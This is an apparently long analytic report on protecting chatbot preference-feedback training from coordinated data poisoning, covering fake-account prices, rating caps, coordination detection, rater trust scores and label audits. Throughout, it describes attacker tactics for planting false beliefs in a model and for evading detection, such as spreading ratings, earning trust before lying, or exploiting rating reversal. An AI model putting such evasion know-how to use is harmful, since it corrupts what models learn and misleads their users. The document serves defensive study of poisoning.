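Even a strict cap on votes per account can leave a close ranking open to manipulation. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing 3 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model, and so did adding 9. Three accounts could add nine votes under a cap of three each. However, the researchers chose those votes with full knowledge of the data. On another dataset, changing the top model took 46 reversals among only 3,355 votes, so the result reflects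 how close the top two models were more than voting in general.

### What a fake account costs

Once a team limits each account, an attacker's obvious response is to get more accounts. Bursztein calls the spread of rate limits a major reason for the black market in accounts and network addresses. The prices below are from different years and kinds of account, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

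| What the attacker has to buy | Price each | Price of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification, UK | $0.10 | $20 |
| Account made by a paid crowdworker (2018) | $0.11 | $22 |
| Text-message verification, US | $0.26 | $52 |
| Text-message verification, Japan | $4.93 | $986 |
| Fake identity document | $200 | $40,000 |
| Established Instagram account | $298 | $59,600 |

The text-message prices are averages for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which introduces an index of what vendors charge to receive a platform's confirmation code. The researchers succeeded in 21% of their attempts to verify US Facebook accounts through one big vendor, and in over 90% through another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since platforms now block many virtual ones. If an attacker had to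 pay for failed attempts too, a 21% success rate would raise the US bill for 200 accounts from $52 to about $250.

However, one phone number can often verify several accounts. Using prices from 2013 and 2014, *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a defender who assumed one number per account would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. It cites a study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts were verified with numbers that had verified five or more accounts. The paper proposes limiting the number of accounts per phone number. In its model, raising the price of a verification code by one cent cost an honest user one cent but added nothing to the costs of an attacker with 60 accounts, because he was sharing SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number raised the attacker's total cost from $5.38 to $8.74 without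 changing the price of a single account. However, it would inconvenience families or colleagues who share a phone.

These prices matter for the poison budget K because the number of ratings an attacker can supply is roughly the money he spends, divided by the price of an account, times the cap. With $1,000, a price of $0.26 and a cap of three, he can supply about 11,500 ratings on one topic. This ignores his other costs, such as disguising where the accounts connect from, but they would have to be very large to reduce the number to 180. If each account needs an identity document that costs $200, the price given in *SoK* (2023), a paper on verifying online users, the same $1,000 buys 15 ratings.

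Counting ratings only from accounts with some history is less intrusive, but attackers may be able to buy such accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found a median price of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Those prices partly reflect followers, which chatbot accounts don't have, so an aged chatbot account would probably cost far less. Attackers can also open their own accounts and wait for them to qualify.

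Well-funded groups already operate on a much larger scale than the example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to copy them. The developers wanted the models' answers and had no apparent interest in ratings, but these accounts would outnumber all 20,000 in the example.

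### Real people and AI agents behind the accounts

Some fake accounts have real people behind them, at least at first. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) examined websites where clients paid crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for a few cents each, to fake popularity. One client paid workers a total of $251.90 to create 2,290 YouTube accounts and hand over the passwords. Methods that look for many accounts made by one person fail here, because each account had a different creator.

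A company's main advantage with paid annotators is that it knows who they are. A vetted worker could undermine this by passing the entry test and then selling or lending the login, so that the company attributes someone else's ratings to the worker. Session records offer some protection, because a new device, a different country or a sudden change in working speed can reveal that someone else is using the account. However, a new device or country can also mean that the worker has bought a laptop or is travelling.

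AI agents make it cheaper still to fill accounts with plausible activity. The University of Cambridge article mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Such an agent could write a new prompt every time, so removing near-duplicates would not catch it. It could also give sensible ratings on every topic except one, the camouflage that worked in Min and colleagues' tests. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human, hardly help because attackers can pay people to solve them, for which Maleki and colleagues use a price of $0.70 per thousand. A company can make impersonation harder in paid annotation by supervising the work in person or on managed computers, but it cannot do this for the public.

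### How coordination shows in the records

A careful attacker's accounts may each seem ordinary, but they still have to work together. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, used this coordination to protect the stored memories of AI agents from planted entries. Their detector ignores the entries' content and checks whether a batch of them shares writers, arrived in a burst or came from similar contexts. It found at least 93% of coordinated attacks without calling a language model. When language models judged the entries one at a time, Llama-3.1-70B caught 31% and the smaller Mistral-7B caught none.

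For ratings, the equivalent signs would be accounts that share a network address or device, signed up in the same hour, rate the same rare topic within minutes of each other, or use prompts with the same structure. That study did not test the method on ratings, and a rating carries less information than a written memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic traced its fraudulent accounts in a similar way, using matching network addresses, request details and signs of shared infrastructure. SecurityBrief UK reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which would make them harder to trace. An attacker who spreads 600 ratings over a month and several network providers would also leave a fainter pattern.

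Honest users also produce these patterns. Students in one university building share a network address, and thousands of people may ask about the same topic in the same hour after a news story. Using these patterns in a trust score is therefore safer than deleting the ratings.

### The price in privacy and lost feedback

All of this requires the company to keep a record of who rated what, attached to conversations that may be about people's health, work or families. It can reduce the privacy risk by replacing the account's ID with a code computed from the ID, the topic and a secret key. An account always gets the same code for the same topic, so the cap still works, but nobody without the key can link the account's ratings on different topics. If the company deletes the key after the training run, it can't link them either. However, trust scores need an account's history across topics, so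 a team that wants them has to use one code per account and accept a greater privacy risk.

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, because people describe themselves in what they write. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, tells visitors that it may publish their conversations without personal information, so people with sensitive questions might reasonably avoid the site.

Some people will also stop giving feedback if they have to log in or supply a phone number. Huang and colleagues recommend logins but warn that people may use the site differently once they aren't anonymous. If phone verification drove away half the honest raters in the example, 200 honest ratings would remain alongside 180 poisoned ones, and the accurate answer's lead would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.1. Verification helps only if it removes a larger share of the poisoned ratings than of the honest ones, and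 a check that costs the attacker $52 may well fail to do that.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) proposes a trusted leaderboard for verified users, with prompts that change often, alongside an open one for everyone else. A team collecting feedback could similarly accept ratings from unverified accounts but limit their combined weight on each topic. If the 200 honest ratings on a topic came from verified accounts, and all unverified accounts together counted for at most 100, fake ratings from unverified accounts could not outvote the honest ones, however many there were. Honest people who prefer to stay anonymous would share those 100 with the attacker, so they would have less influence on the model even though nobody suspects them.

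## Scoring trust in accounts and sessions

A trust score uses an account's past ratings to distinguish careful users from hostile ones, whereas a cap of three ratings applies equally to both. A team can later use the score as a weight in training. The simplest score counts how often an account's ratings agree with some other judgement of the same answers. More elaborate scores estimate the reliability of the raters and the quality of the answers together. All of them measure agreement in some way, so they are only as reliable as the judgements they compare the account's ratings with.

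### Counting agreement

Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, studied a classifier that sorts documents and learns from corrections by the people who use it. They scored each person by

trust = (labels on which the classifier agreed with the person) / (labels the person gave).

Only one person labelled each document, so a majority vote was impossible. Chatbot feedback has the same problem, because usually only the user who received an answer rates it. In simulations with five labellers, some of whom gave random labels or consistently confused certain categories, the classifier learned to ignore the unreliable labellers. It did better when it accepted everyone's labels for the first three rounds and only then dropped labellers who scored below 0.3.

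For chatbots, this kind of score has the flaw of lowering trust in users who correct the model's mistakes, because they disagree with the model, even though their corrections are among the most useful ratings. If the model has already learned a false claim, the score would also raise trust in the people who planted it.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, reduced the circularity by checking each label with a model that hadn't been trained on it. They split the data into parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and compared its predictions with the labels in the part left out. A user's trust score was the average probability these models gave to the user's labels. Coordinated accounts can still raise one another's scores, because when one account's rating is left out, most of the group's other ratings remain in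 the training data.

The researchers tested several ways to use such scores on a small benchmark of 200 messages, about ten per user, each labelled safe or unsafe. Half the data came from trolls. "Ordinary trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while "subtle trolls" wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always labelled them safe. The table gives the error rate of a classifier trained on the data left after filtering.

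| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Subtle trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels one by one | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users entirely | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score each label partly by its user's other labels | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

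Looking at a user's other labels helped a lot against ordinary trolls, as long as the filter kept the user's good labels. Even so, only 54% of the labels removed by the best practical filter were poisoned. Against subtle trolls, all four practical filters did worse than no filter, and only perfect knowledge of the trolls would have helped. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the kind of messages these trolls labelled. A chatbot company would have the same problem with a rare topic that only attackers rate.

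They also tried the approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and a score based partly on a user's other messages identified the bad ones better than a score based on each message alone. However, the scores came from a safety classifier applied to what people wrote to the chatbot, not to their ratings of it.

### Adding a prior

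With a plain agreement rate, an account that has given one rating scores either 0 or 1. A prior avoids this by starting each account with some imaginary ratings. With a prior of 8 agreements and 2 disagreements,

trust = (8 + agreements) / (10 + ratings).

A new account starts at 0.80, and one disagreement lowers it to 0.73. After a few hundred ratings, the prior has little effect on the score. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system at the software company SAP that applies the same method to votes on stored advice for coding agents. It computes each score as (vR + mC)/(v + m), where v is the number of votes, R is the share that are positive, C is the prior's average and m is its weight. The prior above has C = 0.8 and m = 10. The system scores the advice rather than the voters, and its developers have not yet checked whether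 high-scoring advice leads to better code.

The prior's average should be close to how often honest raters are right. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each would have been right about 84% of the time, since two such raters agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. An average of 0.80 is therefore a reasonable starting point.

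The weight is harder to choose. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022), a system that trains an AI agent on yes-or-no feedback from several people, used a weight of only 2. An unknown trainer starts at 0.50, and a single full agreement raises the score to 0.67. To compensate, the system counts an agreement in full only when the trainers' combined answer is nearly certain. If the combined answer has an estimated 70% chance of being right, agreeing with it adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of an agreement.

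Guo and colleagues simulated 50 trainers who each answered about 100 of 1,000 questions. Their method was more accurate than a majority vote in almost every setting, except when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. When trainers are equally reliable, there are no differences in reliability for a trust score to detect. The method also assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance.

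### Estimating raters and answers together

An agreement rate treats the comparison label as correct, although other fallible people or a fallible model supplied it. Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this in 1979, for cases where several people judge the same item. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each possible label when the true label is, say, "A is better". It then alternates between two steps:

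1. Using the current matrices, calculate how probable each true label is for every item.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate each rater's matrix from the labels the rater gave.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the ratings, the odds in favour of A are now (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), which is 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A majority vote would have chosen B. In the next step, the method credits the first rater with 0.8 of a correct answer and the others with 0.2 each, so the gap between their estimated accuracies can widen as the steps repeat.

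Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chatbot comparisons in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They used three labels (A, B and tie) and took the average probability of a correct label as the annotator's trust score. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, 227 annotators made 10,461 comparisons and had an average score of 0.65. Some scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate, so a company using such scores to look for attackers would have suspected these annotators mainly for having done little work.

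The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the inferred labels, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. Its win rate against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, was 38.3%, compared with 35.6% when each annotator had an equal vote. On a harder test, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell slightly from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% with equal votes. DPO cannot use ties, so the modest improvement came with a loss of about a sixth of the data. None of these experiments included deliberate poisoning.

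Annotation projects can pay several people to judge the same pair of answers, but chatbot users rarely rate the same pair. Trust scores for users therefore require a way to compare ratings of different answers, which a reward model provides. If the model learns from thousands of other ratings that raters usually prefer accurate answers on a topic, it can predict how a reliable rater would judge a pair that only one person has seen.

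Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, adds a trust value β_s for each rater s to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(s prefers w to l) = β_s · σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − β_s) · σ(r_l − r_w).

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A β_s of 1 means a reliable rater, 0.5 a random one and 0 one who reverses every preference. A simpler model multiplies the difference in scores by the trust value:

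P(s prefers w to l) = σ(β_s · (r_w − r_l)).

On this scale, 1 means reliable, 0 random and −1 inverted. The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliable rater. When the better answer leads by one point, a Crowd-BT rater with β_s = 0.8 chooses it 64% of the time, and a rater in the simpler model with β_s = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. When it leads by eight points, those figures rise to 80% and 98%. The simpler model suits inattentive people, who notice large differences but miss small ones. Crowd-BT better describes someone who lies in a fixed share of cases, however obvious the right answer is. Neither model describes an attacker who rates honestly on every topic except one.

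### Tests with crowdworkers and simulated robots

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an algorithm called BoRaEM that fits the simpler model. It alternates between updating the answers' scores and the workers' trust values. For each worker, let d_i be the current score of the item chosen in comparison i minus the score of the item rejected. The new trust value is

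β_s = ½ · Σ d_i / (Σ κ_i d_i² + 1),

where κ_i is a number of at most ¼ that the algorithm recalculates in each round, and the 1 comes from a prior. A worker who has made one comparison, and chosen the item that leads by a point, gets a trust value of about 0.4. Without the prior it would be 2, twice the intended maximum. Unlike the prior of 8 and 2, this one pulls unknown workers towards zero, so they start with little influence and have to earn more.

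The researchers used two real datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two people looked older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements of which of two texts was harder to read. On the faces, BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry 79.0%. On the texts, the figures were 69.6% for BoRaEM, 68.0% for Bradley-Terry and 70.0% for Crowd-BT. Trust values made little difference on the faces, possibly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions.

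The difference between plain Bradley-Terry and BoRaEM became large when Shejole and colleagues added fake workers who chose at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave the wrong answer. Plain Bradley-Terry's results worsened substantially as the share of fake workers rose to 44%, while BoRaEM stayed robust.

Trust scores can also make results worse when nobody is attacking. In synthetic data without inverted workers, methods that estimated trust did worse than plain Bradley-Terry when comparisons were scarce, because they had to estimate an extra number for every worker from the same data. The smallest of these datasets had four comparisons per worker. Honest users in the example of 20,000 accounts average about five ratings a week, so a chatbot company could easily face the same problem if it used only one week's feedback.

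Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, used the same formula in a method called TriTrust, but learned the trust values by gradient descent together with a neural reward model. This is closer to how companies train chatbots. All raters start with a trust value just above zero. Each comparison then changes the rater's value in proportion to

(1 − σ(β_s · d)) · d,

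where d is the reward model's score for the chosen option minus its score for the rejected one. Near β_s = 0 this is about d/2. Choices that agree with the reward model push the value up, choices that contradict it push the value down, and random choices roughly cancel out. The method limits trust values to between −1 and 1, because they otherwise grew so large that the reward model stopped learning.

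Tests of TriTrust used four simulated raters who compared the movements of simulated robots. Three were reliable and one always preferred the worse movement. No two raters saw the same pair. Early in training, TriTrust gave the rater who preferred worse movements a negative trust value. On a task that required sweeping an object into a target, a robot trained with TriTrust did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, whereas standard training failed. On a running task, TriTrust beat the alternatives but fell short of training on the true reward. When the fourth rater chose at random instead, an existing method that filters individual comparisons did about as well as TriTrust for much of training.

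These results are encouraging for a small team of annotators who each make many comparisons. Even the smallest experiment testing how much feedback the method needs used 500 comparisons from five raters. A chatbot company would have thousands of accounts with a handful of ratings each, and neither BoRaEM nor TriTrust has been tested on chatbot feedback.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

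A more basic problem with models that allow negative trust is that the ratings alone don't determine which raters are honest. The probability of each rating depends only on the product β_s · (r_w − r_l), which stays the same if every trust value and every reward changes sign. The model would therefore fit the example topic equally well if the 600 hostile ratings came from honest raters and the 400 honest ones from inverted raters, as in the two identical weeks described earlier.

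Hosseini and colleagues prove that, once the scale of the trust values is fixed, this reversal is the only ambiguity that can affect which answer wins. More ratings of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. Their proof requires enough overlap between the pairs that different raters judge, although TriTrust also worked in their tests without any overlap.

The starting values determine which explanation an algorithm finds. TriTrust starts all raters at 0.01, and BoRaEM starts them at 0.8. Both values represent positive trust, so the first estimate of the rewards follows the majority, and the algorithm then treats raters who disagree as unreliable or inverted. This works if most of the ratings are honest. In TriTrust's tests with five raters, results remained unstable without a reliable majority. When inverted raters dominated, performance stayed low even with 10,000 comparisons.

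One of BoRaEM's results seems to contradict this. Shejole and colleagues report that the method performed identically whether every worker started at a positive trust value or at the same value with a minus sign. A negative start should reverse the ranking and produce very low accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation corrected the direction afterwards, using the known answers. The same may be true of their synthetic tests in which trust values were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that neither side had a majority. Neither result should be taken as evidence that the method can withstand a hostile majority, because that requires audited labels.

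### Why sessions need their own scores

So far each rater has had one trust score, but a rater's behaviour can change. Someone may buy an established account, borrow a vetted annotator's login, or build up a good record in order to misuse it. Suppose an account gives 40 honest ratings, all of which agree with the comparison labels, and then 10 false ones in its latest session, all of which disagree. With the prior of 8 and 2, the account still scores

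(8 + 40) / (10 + 50) = 0.80,

exactly what a new account scores. The last session alone scores

(8 + 0) / (10 + 10) = 0.40.

A team could calculate both scores and use the lower one for each rating. The 10 false ratings would then get 0.40, while the earlier ones would keep the account's 0.80. This also avoids the main weakness of removing suspicious users entirely, which in tests by Ju and colleagues was the loss of good ratings along with bad ones.

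None of the studies above scored sessions, so the case for doing so rests on this arithmetic and on evidence that part-time offenders are hard to catch. Some of that evidence comes from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a test for unusual voters on the model-ranking website. For each vote, the test calculates p, roughly the share of past votes on the same two models that were at least as favourable to one of them. After j votes it adds up

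M = −2 · Σ log p

and flags the voter if M exceeds what chance would normally produce. It checks M at five random points in the first 100 votes, so that voters cannot time their behaviour around the checks.

The researchers picked 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" sent 100 times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the unusual users and one normal user. The 12 unusual users it missed did not always behave abnormally. The test also needs many votes. If a voter always picks a side that 20% of past voters picked, M first crosses the threshold at the 15th vote, so a hostile account that voted this way only ten times would not be flagged.

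*SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI answers based on scientific literature, has adopted the same test. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* used a similar one, which simulates many honest voters and flags accounts whose votes are less likely than those of almost all the simulated voters. As the previous section described, attackers could pass this simulation-based test by voting in line with the public ranking on matchups they weren't targeting. All three tests pool votes from an account or network address over time, so a brief run of hostile votes can go unnoticed in a long honest record.

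Session scores have the opposite weakness. Most sessions contain only one or two ratings, and a session with two false ratings still scores 8/12, or 0.67. An attacker could therefore avoid a low score by logging out after every second rating. A team could counter this by scoring each account's last ten ratings, regardless of session. But an attacker who gives one false rating for every four honest ones would score 0.80 over any period, and neither an account score nor a session score would reveal him.

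### Signals from how a session unfolds

Besides checking agreement, a team could use the records described in the previous section to look for at least three other signs of poisoning in a session.

| Signal | How it could reveal poisoning | Honest people who would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A script may rate long answers within a second or two | People who see at a glance that an answer is useless |
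| Concentration on a topic | Each hostile account in the example gives all its ratings on a topic that draws 0.4% of honest ratings | Specialists, and students working on an assignment |
| Prompts that dictate the answer | In the coin-flip attack, the user supplies the false sentence and then approves it | People who ask for a translation or correction of their own text |

No published study appears to have tested any of these signals on chat feedback. The third looks the most promising because attackers could easily change their pace or add ratings on other topics, but would find it harder to make the model write a specific falsehood without supplying it themselves.

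Even a good signal would mostly flag honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a signal appears in 60% of hostile accounts and only 1% of honest ones. Among the example's 20,000 accounts, it would flag 36 of the 60 hostile accounts and 199 honest ones, so about 85% of flagged accounts would be honest. Such a signal could justify lowering an account's trust score somewhat or examining it more closely, but not removing its ratings.

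A team can measure these rates by having staff carry out the attack from test accounts, with their ratings kept out of training, and comparing their sessions with ordinary ones. The result would depend on how inventive the staff were, and real attackers would adapt to any signal they learned about.

### New accounts and trust earned to be spent

A new account starts with the same prior whether it belongs to an honest newcomer or to an attacker who has just paid $0.26 for a verification code. With a prior of 8 and 2 and a cap of three ratings per topic, a new account that gives only three false ratings cannot score below 8/13, or 0.62. An attacker with 200 such accounts could supply 600 poisoned ratings while each account looked only mildly suspicious.

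With a lighter prior, trust scores change faster. If the prior is 1.6 agreements and 0.4 disagreements, a new account still starts at 0.80, but three false ratings lower it to 0.32. An honest newcomer whose first rating disagrees also falls, to 0.53. Starting newcomers near zero, as BoRaEM's prior does, protects the model better, but then people who rate only occasionally, who are most of the honest users, never gain much influence. A company can partly avoid this trade-off by pooling accounts that share a device or signed up together. Thirty accounts with three ratings each then provide 90 ratings of evidence about one possible attacker.

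Attackers can also earn trust deliberately. If a team accepts accounts with a score of at least t, each extra agreement lets an account give about (1 − t)/t more false ratings without falling below t, or 0.43 at t = 0.7. An account with 40 agreements could give 18 false ratings and still score 0.71. The honest ratings take little effort, since an AI agent could supply them and easy questions are enough. Some methods reward easy questions most. Guo and colleagues' system gives the most credit where the group is most certain, and in TriTrust a rater with a trust value near zero gains most from choosing an option with a large lead.

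One of the main advantages of joint estimation is that it can carry trust from one subject to another. In the example, the 60 hostile accounts rate only the attacked topic, whereas many honest accounts have earned trust on other subjects. A joint model could therefore give the 400 honest ratings more total weight than the 600 hostile ones. The attackers could remove this advantage by giving about five honest ratings on other subjects from each account, or 300 in all.

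Separate trust scores for each topic would stop attackers from using trust earned on one topic to gain influence on another. They would also worsen the shortage of data, because few people rate the same topic often. Hosseini and colleagues list TriTrust's single trust value per rater as a limitation. They suggest letting trust vary with the situation but have not tested this. A compromise is to give full credit only for agreements on related topics and partial credit for others.

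### Raters who merely disagree

Negative trust values let a model learn from raters who lie by reversing their ratings. In TriTrust's test, this recovered a quarter of the data that other methods would have to discard or neutralise. Hosseini and colleagues point out that differences in taste are usually not a concern in robotics, where the goal is more standardised, but arise naturally with language models. A user who prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones is not lying, and neither is a doctor who rejects a popular but outdated claim. Reversing their ratings would teach the model the opposite of what they meant.

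Chance alone would produce many such cases. If honest raters match the right answer 84% of the time, about 3% of those who have given five ratings will have been wrong more often than right. If all 19,940 honest accounts in the example gave five ratings, that would be about 640 accounts, more than ten times the number of hostile ones. A strong prior would keep most of these honest accounts' trust values from becoming negative, but it would do the same for the attackers' values.

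Direct comparisons of reversing and removing suspicious labels have given mixed results. When Ju and colleagues judged each label separately, the error rate with ordinary trolls was 23% with reversing and 19% with removing. Reversing did slightly better against trolls who gave every message the same label. With no trolls, reversing raised the error rate from 4% to 6%, and removing raised it to 5%.

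Reversing the ratings of distrusted raters also gives attackers another way to poison the data. An attacker who knows that a company does this could give wrong ratings on easy questions until his trust value is negative. He could then rate the target topic truthfully, and the system would turn each true rating into a false one. His ratings on that topic would look honest to reviewers.

A team can set every negative trust value to zero so that the model doesn't learn the opposite of what an honest dissenter said. The dissenter still loses all influence. The team also gives up whatever it could have learned from consistent liars, which should be very little when they are 60 of 20,000 accounts.

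## Auditing labels when most raters on a topic may be lying

On the attacked topic in the example, 600 of the 1,000 ratings are hostile, so a trust score based on agreement with the majority would favor the attackers. Suppose the prior is 8 agreements and 2 disagreements. A hostile account with ten ratings scores 18/20, or 0.90, while an honest user with two ratings scores 8/12, or 0.67. If the team used these scores as weights, the hostile share of the topic's total weight would rise from 60% to 67%. To avoid this, the team needs audited labels to score raters against.

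### Why no formula can replace an audit

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the problem of the two identical weeks, where the same ratings have opposite right answers, applies to every algorithm.

1. An algorithm that sees only the ratings has to behave the same way in both weeks. Let q be the probability that it chooses answer a.
2. Let Δ be the loss from choosing the wrong answer once. The average loss per question is (1 − q)Δ in the week when a is right and qΔ in the week when b is right.
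3. These losses add up to Δ, so at least one of them is Δ/2 or more, however many ratings the algorithm has seen.

The argument holds however the algorithm combines the ratings, so it covers averages, medians and every trust score that uses ratings alone. (The paper states a weaker bound of Δ/4.)

It does require attackers to be able to make the two weeks match. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a way to do this that avoids the gap in Ghasemi and Crowley's written proof. The attackers imitate the honest raters exactly, except that they shuffle which items get the good ratings. In the example, 400 hostile ratings could imitate the 400 honest ones this way while the other 200 were random. Even a team that knew exactly 40% of the ratings were honest couldn't tell which group of 400 to believe.

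A small amount of outside information can show which raters to trust, even when most are lying. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the team groups raters who rate alike, judges some items itself and keeps the group that agrees with it best. If 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two separate groups of that size to check. The number of items the team has to judge doesn't grow with the number of raters. But the method needs far more ratings per person than chatbot users give. Finding the better half of a set of items with an error of 0.1 takes several hundred judgements by the team and about 300,000 by each rater, ignoring constants in the formulas. The researchers think the number per rater can be reduced.

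*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a team can also remove liars gradually, even if it loses some honest raters too, as long as each round removes a larger fraction of the liars than of the honest raters. For example, removing half of the 600 hostile ratings and a fifth of the 400 honest ones would leave 300 hostile ratings and 320 honest ones.

### Trust scores that only audits can change

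*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) describes an earlier method that gives each rater one weight. After an audit, the method multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−η·|rating − audited value|), where η is the learning rate, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Suppose eight of ten raters are liars who miss the audited value by 1 in every audit, the two honest raters match it, and η is 0.5. The liars start with four times the honest raters' combined weight. After three audits they have slightly less weight than the honest raters, and after ten they have about a thirty-seventh as much.

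In simulations, the Dawid-Skene method described in the previous section worked well when 20% of raters were biased but failed at 60%, while the audited method still worked. Its results got gradually worse as the audits became less accurate. The paper also argues that a liar can keep his influence only if his bias is at most twice the typical audit error.

When all the raters were biased, no method recovered the truth. The paper reports that every rater's weight fell towards zero, but this can't be right for the algorithm as printed, because it rescales the weights so that they always add up to one. A team should therefore also keep trust scores that it doesn't rescale, so that it can notice when a topic has no reliable raters.

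A single weight also fails against someone who rates honestly on every topic except one. The later method by Ghasemi and Crowley, called CESA-LinUCB, makes trust depend on the topic. It describes each prompt by a list of numbers x and learns a matching list θ for each rater:

trust = σ(θ · x).

After each audit, the method sets ℓ to 1 if the rating matches the audited label and 0 if it doesn't, then adds η(ℓ − trust)x to θ. A failed audit lowers the rater's trust on similar prompts and has little effect on unrelated ones. Unaudited ratings never change anyone's trust, so a hostile majority can't raise its own scores. Unaudited ratings still train the model, with each rating's squared error multiplied by the rater's trust on that prompt.

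### What the simulation tested

The simulation had ten raters. Two were honest, three told the truth on half of the prompts and reversed their ratings on the other half, and five gave nearly full marks to everything. Ghasemi and Crowley describe this group as 80% adversarial, although the five who approved everything gave no information about which answer was better. On the prompts where the three who sometimes lied were truthful, even a plain average would rank the answers correctly. On the rest, they outvoted the two honest raters.

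CESA-LinUCB learned to follow the honest raters, and its total loss levelled off. The losses of two methods without audits kept growing, and using the median was worse than using the average. When the team audited less than about 1% of rounds, the trust scores did not settle. Results improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, then changed little.

Copying the 5% figure directly would be a mistake. All ten simulated raters judged every answer, so each audit checked ten ratings. Auditing 5% of 5,000 rounds, the length of one of the paper's tests, would check each rater 250 times. In the example with 20,000 accounts, auditing 5% of the 100,000 ratings gives one check for every four accounts, a thousand times fewer per rater.

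The data were also synthetic, the liars followed fixed rules and the audits were sound. The theory allows some audit errors, but it requires audits to identify reliable raters more often than chance and doesn't cover attackers who corrupt the audits. Ghasemi and Crowley list a comparison method that learns from the audits alone, but don't give its result in their discussion. Without that result, we can't tell how much the raters' feedback added.

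### Trusting a liar costs more than doubting an honest rater

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Suppose an answer's true quality is 0.2, and a liar who always reports 1.0 keeps a tenth of the total weight. The estimate settles at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. Collecting more ratings from the same people increases the model's confidence in 0.28 without moving the estimate closer to 0.2.

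If the team distrusts some honest raters instead, the estimate still approaches the truth, but more slowly. If it keeps a share ρ of the honest weight, the part of the loss that comes from uncertainty grows by a factor of about 1/√ρ. Keeping half multiplies it by about 1.4, and keeping a quarter doubles it. This supports being cautious about whom to trust on topics where a false belief could hurt someone. However, it assumes that honest raters differ only by random error. If the distrusted ones share a different view, leaving them out also changes what the model learns.

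### What a random 5% audit would find

Auditing a random 5% of the ratings in the example would require 5,000 checks. If each took five minutes, that would be more than 400 hours of work for one week's feedback. Only about 50 of the checked ratings would be on the attacked topic, and about 30 of those would be hostile.

Thirty checks spread over 60 accounts provide little evidence about any single account. Each hostile account gives ten ratings, so the chance that the audit misses all ten is 0.95^10, or 60%. About 36 of the accounts would not be checked at all. Most of the others would fail just one check, which an honest user could easily do too.

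However, 50 checks are enough to judge the topic as a whole. If honest raters are correct about 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, a normal topic would have about eight failures in 50 checks, so thirty or more would be a clear warning.

After that warning, the team can learn much more by auditing the claim than by auditing ratings one at a time. All 1,000 ratings in the example compare the same two answers, so once reviewers establish which answer is accurate, they have a correct label for all of them. The trust score of a hostile account with ten false ratings then falls from 0.90 to 8/20, or 0.40, and the score of an honest user with two correct ratings rises from 0.67 to 10/12, or 0.83.

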